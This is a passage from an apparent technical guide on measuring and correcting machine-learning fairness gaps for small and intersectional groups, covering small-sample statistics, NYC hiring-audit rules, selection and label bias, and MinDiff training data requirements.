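A team can correct the variance of the measured rates by subtracting the sampling variance. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, their variance is 36. Subtracting a sampling variance of about 22.5 (a standard error of about 4.7 points) leaves 13.5, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points.

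Putting an interval around this estimate requires another correction. Bootstrapping, which resamples the test data to see how much a result varies, adds a second round of sampling noise to the first, so Lum and colleagues subtract the noise twice. On the census income data, differences that looked statistically significant under the usual measures were no longer significant after this correction. The corrected variance can help decide whether a model's performance varies much across groups, but it doesn't identify the groups the model fails.

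Small samples also distort the metrics for a single group. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, studied 21 metrics and found that their distributions can jump when a group gains or loses one member. For example, if a tool selects half of a large comparison group, a small group fails the four-fifths rule for selection rates when the tool selects less than 40% of its members. Even if the tool treats both groups the same way, a group of 10 fails by chance 17% of the time, when the tool selects three or fewer members. A group of 11 fails 27% of the time, when it selects four or fewer.

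Some metrics also become undefined in small groups. If 10% of people are truly positive, a random group of 10 has a 35% chance of containing no positives, which would leave its true positive rate undefined. Software that silently replaces an undefined result with zero, or drops it, will distort any comparison.

Briscoe and colleagues found marked distortion below 50 examples and almost none at around 100. They call it "sample-size-induced bias" but note that it is not bias in the classical sense. An ordinary rate, such as the selection rate, still averages out to its true value over repeated samples, but a ratio to the highest measured rate does not. The highest rate is often partly luck, which makes every other group's ratio look too low. Although these distortions fade at around 100 examples, a team needs more than that to measure a modest gap.

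### A test that adapts to group size

The size-adaptive test from Ferrara and colleagues works as follows for selection rates.

1. Count the people selected and rejected, inside the group and outside it.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, compute a 95% interval for the gap from the normal distribution.
3. Otherwise, begin with a prior, a description of which rates are plausible before seeing the data. The default is flat, which has the effect of adding one imaginary person to each count.
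4. Combine the prior with the counts. The result is a Dirichlet distribution, which gives the probability of every possible split of the population into the four categories.
5. Draw many splits from it, compute the gap for each, and take the middle 95% as the interval.
6. Report a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

Suppose a tool selects half of a large population but only 1 of 10 people in a group. The interval for the group's selection rate is 2% to 41%, which is entirely below 50%, so the test reports a disparity. If the tool selects 2 of the 10, the interval is 6% to 52%, which includes 50%, so the test doesn't report a disparity.

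The earlier minimum of 35 people applied to a model that rejects 90% of people overall, and the minimum rises steeply with the rejection rate. If the model rejects a large comparison group at rate r and rejects all n people in a smaller group, then with a flat prior the smaller group can show a disadvantage only if rⁿ⁺¹ is below 0.025.

| Rejection rate outside the group | Smallest group that can show a disadvantage |
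|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |
| 98% | 182 |

A hiring tool that rejects 98% of applicants could therefore reject all 181 members of a group without the test flagging a gap. The result would be "fail to reject the null hypothesis", the same as for a large group with no gap. A team should report such groups as too small to test.

For very small groups, the result also depends heavily on the prior. For a group of two people in the census income data, the flat prior gave an interval of −19 to 49 points for the gap, while priors that Ferrara and colleagues took from the training data gave much narrower ones, such as −24 to 1. The normal method gave a misleadingly narrow interval of −20.4 to −19.2 points, because it treats a selection rate of 0 out of 2 as certain. Bootstrapping gave the same interval, since resampling two rejected people can only produce rejected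 people. For a group of 1,522, all the methods agreed closely.

The cut-off of 30 seems safe. Over 20 random splits of the census data, the test flagged 1,097 disparities with a cut-off of 30 and between 1,096 and 1,098 with any cut-off from 10 to 1,000. With a cut-off of 1, which uses the normal method almost everywhere, it flagged 1,159. A team that tests 140 groups still has to correct for the number of tests. (Some training methods use similar tests to decide which gaps to penalise.)

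### Borrowing strength from other groups

A test can only say that a small group's rate is uncertain. Shrinkage tries to improve the estimate by pulling the measured rate towards a value that other groups suggest, and pulling harder when the group is small. A common formula is

estimate = m + w × (measured rate − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here m is the average rate across groups, τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates, σ² is the variance that one example contributes, and n is the number of examples. Suppose the average false positive rate is 10%, so σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points. Three groups all have a measured rate of 30%:

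| Acceptable comments | Wrongly flagged | Weight w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.22 | 14.3% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.74 | 24.7% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.97 | 29.3% |

The formula attributes most of the smallest group's result to chance and keeps nearly all of the largest group's.

Herlihy and colleagues refine this idea with structured regression, which pulls each group towards a rate that its attributes predict.

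1. Measure each group's rate in the ordinary way.
2. Describe the group by its race, age and sex, by its exact combination of the three, and by averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the measured rates from these features, giving large groups more weight.
4. Penalise large coefficients. With no penalty, the formula reproduces the measured rates, and with a very strong one, it gives every group the same rate.
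5. Choose the strength of the penalty that best predicts data left out of the fitting.

The estimate for older Hispanic women then draws on other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. If those attributes predicted a false positive rate of 20%, a weight of 0.22 would turn the measured 30% into about 22% instead of 14%. (The regression's penalty doesn't follow the simple formula exactly, but the effect is similar.)

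To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues repeatedly drew 5,000 records from a pool of nearly 74,000 hospital admissions and treated the rates in the full pool as the truth. Structured regression and two simpler kinds of shrinkage came much closer to the truth than the ordinary rates did, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Certainty improved less, with intervals from the regression at most about 20% narrower than ordinary ones. Roughly 56% more data would narrow the ordinary intervals by the same amount, for example nine patients instead of six.

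Shrinkage reduces the average error of the estimates across all groups, but it can increase the error for a group unlike the others, which is often the group an audit is looking for. Suppose Buolamwini and Gebru had found only 22 darker-skinned women, as in IJB-A, and shrunk Microsoft's 20.8% error rate towards the 7.7% predicted from skin type and sex separately. With the same τ and σ² as above, the estimate would have been about 13%. A team should therefore publish the measured rate and its interval beside any shrunken estimate.

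The regression can also test whether a crossed group fares worse than its separate attributes predict. In data from five commercial speech recognisers, Herlihy and colleagues averaged the results for each of 105 speakers. They found that race and sex each affected the error rate, but found no evidence that any combination had an extra effect. They note that such an effect could still exist, since the sample was small.

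Briscoe and colleagues offer a simpler correction. They recommend adding 5 to 20 imaginary people to the group's confusion matrix, divided among the four outcomes in the same proportions as everyone else. In experiments on income and reoffending data, this brought all 15 metrics they tested closer to their full-sample values. The correction assumes that the rest of the data are a reasonable guide to the group, which is a serious drawback when the purpose is to find gaps. Adding 10 imaginary people to a group of 10 makes half the evidence come from outside the group, so on average it halves any real gap in selection rates.

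### Merging groups and collecting more data

Merging groups is the simplest remedy. Dropping disability from the 140 groups leaves 70, and then using two age bands instead of five leaves 28, with an average of 357 positives each. Merging relies on the model having similar error rates across the merged groups. If it makes errors on 30% of one group of 40 and 5% of another group of 160, the merged rate is 10%, which may look normal. Herlihy and colleagues criticise catch-all categories such as "other" for this reason, since their members often have little in common beyond belonging to small groups.

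A team should have a reason for merging particular groups. Buolamwini and Gebru merged neighbouring skin types because a label from a photograph could easily be off by one type. A team should also decide on mergers before it sees the error rates, because otherwise it can hide one group's high error rate by merging it with a group that has a lower one.

A team that collects more data doesn't have to assume that groups are alike, but the amount required is large. To detect a fall in the true positive rate from 80% to 70%, a team needs about 165 positives from the group, even with unlimited data on everyone else. If 10% of the group's members are positives, that means 1,650 people, or 231,000 across all 140 groups. To find 1,650 people in the group with 5 members per 100,000 records, a team collecting at random would need 33 million records.

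A team has to choose a few crossed groups, preferably those most at risk given history or the system's expected use, and collect data where those groups are common. *Gender Shades* used official portraits from African parliaments, which helped it include 271 darker-skinned women, compared with 22 in IJB-A. But people found in such places may differ from the rest of their group, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs than on official portraits.

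### The four-fifths rule

Official rules often use a fixed ratio instead of statistics. Under the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, whose future is uncertain, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's.

When groups are small, one decision can change whether an employer passes the four-fifths rule. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6. Selecting one more woman raises it to 0.8, and the employer passes. When groups are large, an employer can pass despite a gap that is almost certainly real. Selecting 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women gives a passing ratio of 0.82, although the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 10 percentage points.

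Under the guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may also consider results over a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. A ratio above four-fifths can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. Employers only have to assess adverse impact for groups that make up at least 2% of the relevant labour force.

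### New York City's hiring audits

The New York City hiring audits discussed earlier come from Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023. It prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The Rules of the City of New York's *Bias Audit* section requires results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two crossed, which makes 14 intersectional categories. The auditor calculates each category's selection rate and compares it with the highest one:

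impact ratio = the category's selection rate / the highest category's selection rate

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of people who score above the overall median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

In the city's example, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, an impact ratio of 0.979. Crossing sex with race and ethnicity shows a larger gap. White men have the highest selection rate, 52.2%, and Native American women have the lowest, 41.2% (7 of 17), for a ratio of 0.789. Because the group is so small, selecting one more Native American woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Even if their true rate equalled the overall rate, a group of 17 would fall below four-fifths of the white men's rate about 39% of the time.

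Crossing race with sex can still miss differences between types of job. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency. Women were 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired, with no statistically significant disparity, but the impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.786 in jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 in full-time jobs.

### Who falls below 2%

The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the reason, the number of applicants and the selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio. Tomar points out that this exception comes from the city's implementing rules, not the law itself. The city could presumably change it without passing a new law.

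In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), who work for Eticas, a company that sells bias audits, use the 2020 census to list the groups this affects. When racial groups are split by sex, Native American, Pacific Islander and mixed-race men and women each make up less than 2% of New Yorkers. These six categories cover about 253,000 people, most of them mixed-race. Mixed-race people are a little over 3% of the city, so they fall below the 2% limit only because the audit crosses race with sex. Applicants for a particular job may have a different mix.

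In practice, results for small groups are often missing. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 audit reports that found information missing for 20% of 386 impact ratios, mainly for Indigenous groups. Applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded are a separate problem. Many employers publish no audit results. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 finding that 5% of 391 employers covered by New York City's Local Law 144 had posted audits, though employers have wide latitude to decide that the law doesn't apply to their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations from the state comptroller's audit of the law's enforcement.

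Auditors who leave categories out say that such small numbers don't allow meaningful statistical analysis, and for 17 people they are right. The 95% interval for the Native American women's selection rate runs from 22% to 64%, so their impact ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2. A very small group can also distort the other groups' ratios. In the city's second example, which covers 168 people, 3 of 4 Pacific Islander men scored above the median. If the fourth had too, every other group would have been compared with their 100% rate, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75.

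Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the 2% exception because it leaves out groups that the law exists to protect and that are often the most vulnerable to bias. If auditors never examine these groups, employers also have little reason to gather better data on them.

The exception is hard to defend even on statistical grounds, because precision depends on the number of people in a group, not its share of the data. In the city's second example, the auditor must include a group of 4 people because they make up 2.4% of the total, but in a much larger audit, an auditor could leave out a group of thousands.

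| People in the audit | 2% of them | 95% interval around a selection rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 43% to 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 49.3% to 50.7% |

A rule with a minimum count would avoid this. It could require auditors to report every category's rate with an uncertainty interval, but not let categories below the minimum serve as the benchmark for the others. Auditors can also enlarge small groups by combining data from several employers, as in the city's first example, where a vendor supplies the records. If 20 such audits each had 17 Native American women and the same selection rate, the combined 340 women would give an impact ratio between about 0.69 and 0.89. That would rule out the most extreme possibilities, but not settle whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

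## When a large sample still misleads

Collecting more data reduces only the error from random sampling. The people in the data may still differ from the people the system will serve, the outcome labels may be wrong for one group, some people may be assigned to the wrong group, or one group may have harder cases. Any of these problems can create or hide a gap between groups in a data set of any size.

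### Samples that don't match the people served

Selection bias occurs when the way a team gathers data makes the people in it differ from the people the system will serve. Having too few people from a group makes its results less certain but doesn't push them in one direction. Results can be systematically wrong when a person's chance of being in the data depends on both group and outcome.

Suppose a model flags patients who may have a disease. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are sick, and the model works equally well for both. The team's data include 80% of the healthy patients in each group, but 50% of A's sick patients and only 25% of B's. (These selection rates come from a simulation by Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*.)

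| | All of A | All of B | A in the data | B in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, flagged | 300 | 300 | 150 | 75 |
| Sick, missed | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Healthy, flagged | 60 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 540 | 540 | 432 | 432 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 83% | 83% | 76% | 61% |

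In the data, the model's flags look about 15 points less reliable for B than for A, although no such gap exists among the actual patients. With a thousand times as many patients, the 95% interval around the estimate of 61% for B would extend only 0.3 points each way, but the true figure would still be 83%.

Selecting patients unevenly can also hide a gap between groups. If only 200 of B's 1,000 patients are sick and the model's true and false positive rates stay the same, 65% of B's flags are correct, compared with 83% of A's. But if the data include only 30% of A's sick patients and 80% of all other patients in both groups, 65% of the flags in each group's data are correct.

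The true and false positive rates don't change in these examples because each rate uses only sick patients or only healthy ones. They do change if selection also depends on how easy a case is to detect. Suppose half of the sick people in B have a mild form of the disease, and the model detects 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, or 75% overall. If people in B reach the hospital only when their disease is severe, the measured true positive rate is 90%, and the model appears to serve B best even though B has the worst access to care.

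Selection also affects what a model learns. In the table, 40% of each group is sick, but in the data only 29% of A and 17% of B are. A model trained on these data would underestimate risk for both groups, especially B. A fairness objective can't correct this, because the low scores match the rates in the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that when selection depends on both outcome and group, even the best model for the selected data may not give scores that mean the same thing for each group in the full population. If selection depends only on group or on the model's inputs, the best model that uses both group and inputs remains correct.

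A team that knows the selection rates can undo their effect by weighting each person by one divided by their chance of selection. B's 75 correct flags then count four times each and its 48 false ones 1.25 times each, which gives 300 correct flags and 60 false ones, so 83% of the flags are correct. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) describes work by Wadekar and Reiter that uses survey and test-selection probabilities to estimate error rates for a whole population. Most teams don't know their selection rates, but they can at least compare the share of positives in each group with an outside survey.

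*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) shows that the wrong mix of groups in training data can also make a fairness method look better than it is. Suppose the wrong mix adds 5 percentage points to an ordinary model's error rate on the real population, and a fairness constraint happens to remove that error but adds 2 points of its own. The constraint then appears to improve accuracy by 3 points, although correcting the mix without the constraint would have improved it by 5.

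### Labels that are wrong for one group

The best-known example of a misleading outcome label comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such programs scored about 200 million Americans a year. The program didn't use race as an input. It predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

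The researchers compared scores with later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified for extra care automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Tests for high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

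The cause was the label the program was trained to predict, which was medical cost. Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured patients, and that distrust and doctors' bias may reduce its use further. The program still looked fair as a predictor of cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

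To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three new models on the same hospital's records, changing only the label.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
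|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but had a much smaller effect on how well each model found expensive or sick patients.

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on a larger sample of 3.7 million patients and still found the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to replace the label with a combination of health and cost, leaving the inputs and training process unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

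A fairness objective could have made the original program worse. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so a penalty on the gap in selection rates would have pushed their share down towards 11.9%.

The health measures may also be imperfect, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses and test results. If this affected Black patients more, the true gap in health was larger than the measured gap.

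### Groups with harder cases

Groups also differ in case mix, the proportion of easy and hard cases among their members. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports NIST's tests of 189 face recognition programs on 18 million images. In US police photographs, the programs failed more often on Asian and American Indian people than on white and Black people. This difference may reflect the time between photographs rather than race.

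An invented example shows how ageing could create such a gap. A program fails to match 0.5% of pairs of photographs taken less than five years apart and 2% of pairs taken further apart, whatever the person's race. If 80% of one group's pairs are less than five years apart and only 30% of another's are, the failure rates are 0.8% and 1.55%. The program really does fail almost twice as often on the second group, but newer photographs would prevent more of those failures than a fairness objective would.

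The ranking of groups by failure rate also depended on the type of photograph. Black people had the lowest failure rates in police photographs, which use standard lighting. In photographs taken at border crossings, failure rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues saw that bright backgrounds often left dark-skinned faces underexposed. Holding lighting constant could make a comparison cleaner, but Barocas and colleagues warn that testing only in good light would hide this type of failure.

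### Why the best possible model can have gaps

Pfohl and colleagues consider a model that gives the true probability of the outcome for every combination of inputs. They show that this model will usually perform unequally across groups whose data differ, even with accurate labels and a representative sample. Which performance measures should match across groups depends on how the data arose.

**Covariate shift** means that groups differ in their inputs, but people with the same inputs have the same risk in every group. Suppose a disease affects 60% of people with a warning sign and 20% of people without it. Half of group A has the sign, compared with a fifth of group B. The model flags anyone whose risk is above 50%, so it flags exactly the people with the sign.

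| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign: sick, healthy | 300, 200 | 120, 80 |
| No sign: sick, healthy | 100, 400 | 160, 640 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |

No model that uses only this sign can be more accurate for either group, yet the true positive rates differ by 32 points. A given score still means the same thing in both groups.

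**Label shift** means that the outcome is more common in some groups, but people with the outcome have similar inputs in every group, as do people without it. For example, a disease might cause the same symptoms in everyone but affect half of group A and a tenth of group B. Any model that uses only symptoms will have the same true positive rate in both groups, and the same false positive rate. Suppose it flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. Then 89% of its flags are correct in A, but only 47% in B. If the model also used each person's group, it could give accurate probabilities, but nobody in B would exceed a 50% threshold, so B's true positive rate would fall from 80% to zero.

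The table gives the paper's results for the best possible model, including cases that fit neither description.

| How the data arose | Without group membership as an input | With group membership as an input |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Scores mean the same in every group, but error rates can differ | Same result |
| Label shift | Error rates match, but scores can mean different things | Scores mean the same, but error rates can differ |
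| The same inputs carry different risks in different groups, for other reasons | Neither need match | Scores mean the same, but error rates can differ |

### Weighted evaluation

To find out whether a difference in the data explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation.

1. Choose what to hold equal, such as the model's inputs, the true outcome or the model's score.
2. Give everyone in the test set a weight equal to the chance that a person with the same inputs (or outcome, or score) belongs to the group in question.
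3. Compute the model's performance on the whole test set with these weights, which gives it the group's mix.
4. Subtract this figure from the group's own performance. If the difference is close to zero, the factor held equal explains the gap.

In the covariate shift example, 200 of the 700 people with the warning sign belong to B, so each of the 700 gets a weight of 2/7. Each person without the sign gets 800/1,300, or 8/13. The weighted true positive rate is 43%, the same as B's own, so the sign being less common in B fully explains B's low rate.

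Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to Californian census survey data from 2013 to 2018, comparing six racial and ethnic groups. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its data covered about 950,000 people, and the share earning that much ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. A second model predicted which people on low incomes had public health insurance. Differences in inputs between groups explained much more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity as an input also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people whose other inputs were the same had different chances of being publicly insured depending on their group. The researchers didn't use the survey's weights, so their results may not represent California as a whole.

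A model can perform badly even when the difference is near zero. Suppose it handles certain symptoms badly, and those symptoms are common in B. It will make the same mistakes about people in A who have them, so weighting by symptoms will make the gap disappear. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish this kind of failure from a gap that even the best model would have. Weighting by inputs also reveals little if hardly anyone outside the group has similar inputs, because the method then compares the group with itself.

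### How the test set changes the gap

The choice of test examples can change the measured gap even if the model stays the same. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied a live classifier used to act against content that broke a product's rules. They found that different ways of generating the test data gave significantly different false positive rates. When they sampled content in proportion to how much people used it, one group's false positive rate was 5.3 times everyone else's, and a second group's was 2.18 times.

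Part of the difference came from case mix. Several human raters scored each example, and the group's acceptable content more often had an average score close to the limit, where even people were unsure. Beutel and colleagues therefore compared content with similar ratings:

gap = sum over ratings a of pₐ × (group's false positive rate at a − everyone else's false positive rate at a)

The weight pₐ sets how much each rating counts. The weights can be equal or follow the mix of ratings in one of the groups. The paper later gives ratios of 2.62 and 1.76 for the same model, apparently after this adjustment. The adjustment reduced both ratios but left a substantial gap.

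Comparing content with similar ratings relies on the raters being fair, which Beutel and colleagues assume. If raters wrongly treat a dialect as borderline abuse, the comparison would hide the same mistake in the model. Beutel and colleagues also note that the classifier's past performance affects what content is available for testing. People whose posts it often removed may have stopped posting, which is another form of selection bias.

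Choices made after the model has produced its predictions also affect fairness scores. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* cites experiments in which merging groups, excluding records or changing the test subset gave different fairness scores for identical predictions. In its own comparison on census data, changing only the population weights altered the measured difference between groups.

### Protect the group or repair the data?

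Before adding a group to the training objective, a team should check whether faulty data explains the gap. These checks can also reveal a problem even when the measurements show no gap.

| Possible fault | How to check | What to repair first |
|---|---|---|
| The data leave out many of one group's positive cases | Compare each group's outcome rate with an outside survey or register | Reweight the data or find the missing cases |
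| The label understates the outcome for one group | Take people with equal scores and compare them on another measure of the outcome | Replace the label |
| One group has harder cases | Compare people with similar inputs or in similar conditions | Fix the conditions, such as old photographs, or collect better inputs |

A gap that remains after these repairs is a better candidate for a fairness objective. The team can train a separate model for the group, or give the group more weight in training, and measure performance on held-out examples. If performance improves, the original model was serving the group worse than the data allowed. In the income experiment, a given score didn't mean the same thing for the smallest group, a combination of Indigenous and Pacific Islander people, as it did for others. Training a separate model reduced this problem, but adding race and ethnicity as an input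 did not. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small share of the data may have been the reason.

If performance doesn't improve, the available inputs may contain too little information about the group's members, and closing the gap can cause many false positives. In the warning sign example, raising B's true positive rate from 43% to 75% requires finding 90 more sick people among the 800 without the sign. The model can't tell which of the 800 are sick, so it would have to flag about 450 of them at random, including 360 healthy people. B's false positive rate would rise from 11% to 61%. A second medical test could find the same 90 people with far fewer false positives, so the team should look for one before it adds a penalty.

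## How many examples of a group training needs

If a gap remains after a team has ruled out faulty data, the team can consider training the model to reduce it. No general formula gives the number of examples the group needs. The most specific guidance comes from MinDiff, the Google method that penalises differences between two groups' scores.

### How MinDiff uses data

MinDiff needs three sets of examples. For a gap in false positive rates, TensorFlow tells developers to prepare these:

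| Set | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Original training set | Every example, positive and negative | Ordinary loss |
| Sensitive set | Truly negative examples from the group | Penalty |
| Non-sensitive set | Truly negative examples from outside the group | Penalty |

The two penalty sets contain only truly negative examples because only those can become false positives. Adding positive examples could do harm. Suppose 40% of comments about one group are abusive, compared with 10% of other comments. A perfect classifier would give comments about that group higher scores on average, so a penalty calculated from all comments would push it to miss abuse. To reduce a gap in false negative rates, the developer uses only truly positive examples.

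Each MinDiff training step takes a batch from the original training set and each of the two penalty sets, so every step includes the group, however rare it is in the full data. TensorFlow's guide to preparing MinDiff data uses 128 original examples and 32 from each penalty set. The penalty examples can come from the original training set, and only they need group labels.

One form of the penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares scores in pairs:

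MMD² = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

S(A, B) is the average similarity between a score from set A and a score from set B, and the other two terms are the average similarities within each set. A common measure of the similarity between scores x and y is exp(−(x − y)²/2w²), which is 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width w.

Suppose two acceptable comments about a religion score 0.5 and 0.3, two other acceptable comments score 0.2 and 0.1, and w is 0.2. Then MMD² = 0.803 + 0.941 − 2 × 0.487 = 0.77. If training lowers the first two scores to 0.3 and 0.1, MMD² falls to 0.06. This penalty reaches zero only when the two sets of scores have the same distribution, a stricter condition than equal false positive rates at one threshold.

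### The 5,000-example guidance

TensorFlow reports that MinDiff has worked well in past applications with 5,000 examples in each penalty set. This figure comes from experience and wasn't derived as a minimum. TensorFlow warns that using less data raises the risk of worse performance, though it says the loss may be acceptable. It doesn't report how many smaller sets Google tried or where the method began to fail.

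The 5,000 examples must all have the relevant label. If 80% of comments about disability are acceptable, a team needs 6,250 such comments to get 5,000 acceptable ones for training against wrongful flags, and 25,000 to get 5,000 abusive ones for training against missed abuse. If one comment in 11 mentions a disability, the team would need a random sample of 275,000 comments to get those 25,000.

TensorFlow's data guide works with far fewer examples. Its example trains a model to reduce the gap in false negative rates between men and women in census income data, using 9,768 training records. These include 2,063 high-income men, which the guide calls enough to try, and 385 high-income women, which it calls probably too few. Using the full data set raises the number of high-income women to 1,179, described as "enough to try as a first pass". The guide warns developers to watch for overfitting,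 where a model learns details of the training data that don't hold elsewhere.

The batch sizes show why. One pass through 9,768 records takes 77 batches, and filling 32 places in each takes 2,464 examples. A set of 1,179 women would have to supply each record about twice per pass, and a set of 385 more than six times. (The guide also gives a second version of its code, which it describes as equivalent. That version selects people with low incomes, so a developer who copied it would train against the wrong gap.)

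### A comment classifier and the religions it left out

*Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness* (Misherghi and Greenspan, 2020) demonstrates MinDiff on a classifier of toxic comments. Misherghi and Greenspan first measured false positive rates by the religion mentioned in a comment. The rates were clearly higher for comments that mentioned Jews or Muslims. For some other religions, the data had so few comments that the confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the rates were higher.

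They applied the penalty only to the two groups they were confident about, which had 9,688 and 3,906 examples, and compared those groups with comments that mentioned only Christians. The gap in false positive rates between the worst-served group and the majority fell from 0.024 to 0.006, or from 24 to 6 extra wrongful flags per 1,000 acceptable comments.

Misherghi and Greenspan present this as a demonstration of the software, with one category, one error rate and no tuning, so it is weak evidence of how well MinDiff works in general. It also doesn't show that 3,906 examples are enough for a group on its own. Their code put both groups into one penalty set, and the larger group made up about 71% of it. A model could reduce such a penalty mostly by correcting scores for the larger group, although here the false positive rates of both groups improved.

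Comments that mentioned only other religions were in neither penalty set. They stayed in the ordinary training data, but nothing in the objective rewarded the model for treating them better. The decision threshold also dropped from 0.45 to 0.40 to keep the overall false positive rate about the same. Suppose the test data hold 200 acceptable comments about Hindus, of which 6 score above 0.45 and 10 above 0.40. If training leaves those scores unchanged, the lower threshold raises the group's false positive rate from 3% to 5%. But training might instead have lowered the scores, since comments about different religions share vocabulary. Misherghi and Greenspan say that results for the smallest groups are unpredictable, so we can't tell from the demonstration whether these groups gained or lost.

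Leaving these groups out of the penalty was reasonable, because nobody knew whether the model was failing them. But unless somebody collects more comments about them, as Misherghi and Greenspan suggest, the same groups will have too little data to be included in any later round of training.

### What theory says about a minimum

Learning theorists use "sample complexity" for the number of examples at which a property of the training data will also hold, approximately and with high probability, for the whole population. Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, apply the idea to separate groups. Their fairness requirement is that similar people get similar predictions, apart from a small share of pairs. For linear models, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to

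R² × φ² × ln(1/δ) / (ε₁² × ε₂²)

R is the size of the largest input, and φ is the size of the model's coefficients. The guarantee may fail with probability δ. ε₁ is the extra share of pairs that may break the rule in the population, and ε₂ is the extra difference allowed between two similar people's predictions. Halving both ε₁ and ε₂ multiplies the requirement by 16.

The formula leaves out an unknown constant, so it can rank groups by need but can't say how many examples any of them requires. Balashankar and Lees ranked four groups in the census income data:

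| Group | Examples | Rank by examples (1 = fewest) | Rank by need (1 = least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 2,129 | 1 | 1 |
| Black men | 2,616 | 2 | 4 |
| White women | 8,642 | 3 | 3 |
| White men | 19,174 | 4 | 2 |

Black men had the greatest need and the second-fewest examples, so Balashankar and Lees would collect data on them first. The low figure for Black women may understate their need, because the coefficients come from a model fitted to the group itself, and a model that has learned little from a group may have small coefficients.

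The paper also quotes a worst-case bound that does give a count. To keep the error rate below ε in all of k groups, a model of complexity d may need dk(1 − δ)/(4ε) examples. With d = 108, k = 4, and ε and δ both set to 5%, that is 2,052 examples across the four groups. The paper drops the 4 from the denominator when it applies the bound, which would give 8,208. The bound is for the hardest problem such a model could face, so it is a poor guide to how many examples a particular group in a particular data set needs.

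### How errors fall as data grow

A learning curve is more practical, because a team can fit one to its own data. It shows how a group's error rate changes with the amount of training data:

error = a/n^p + b/N^q + c

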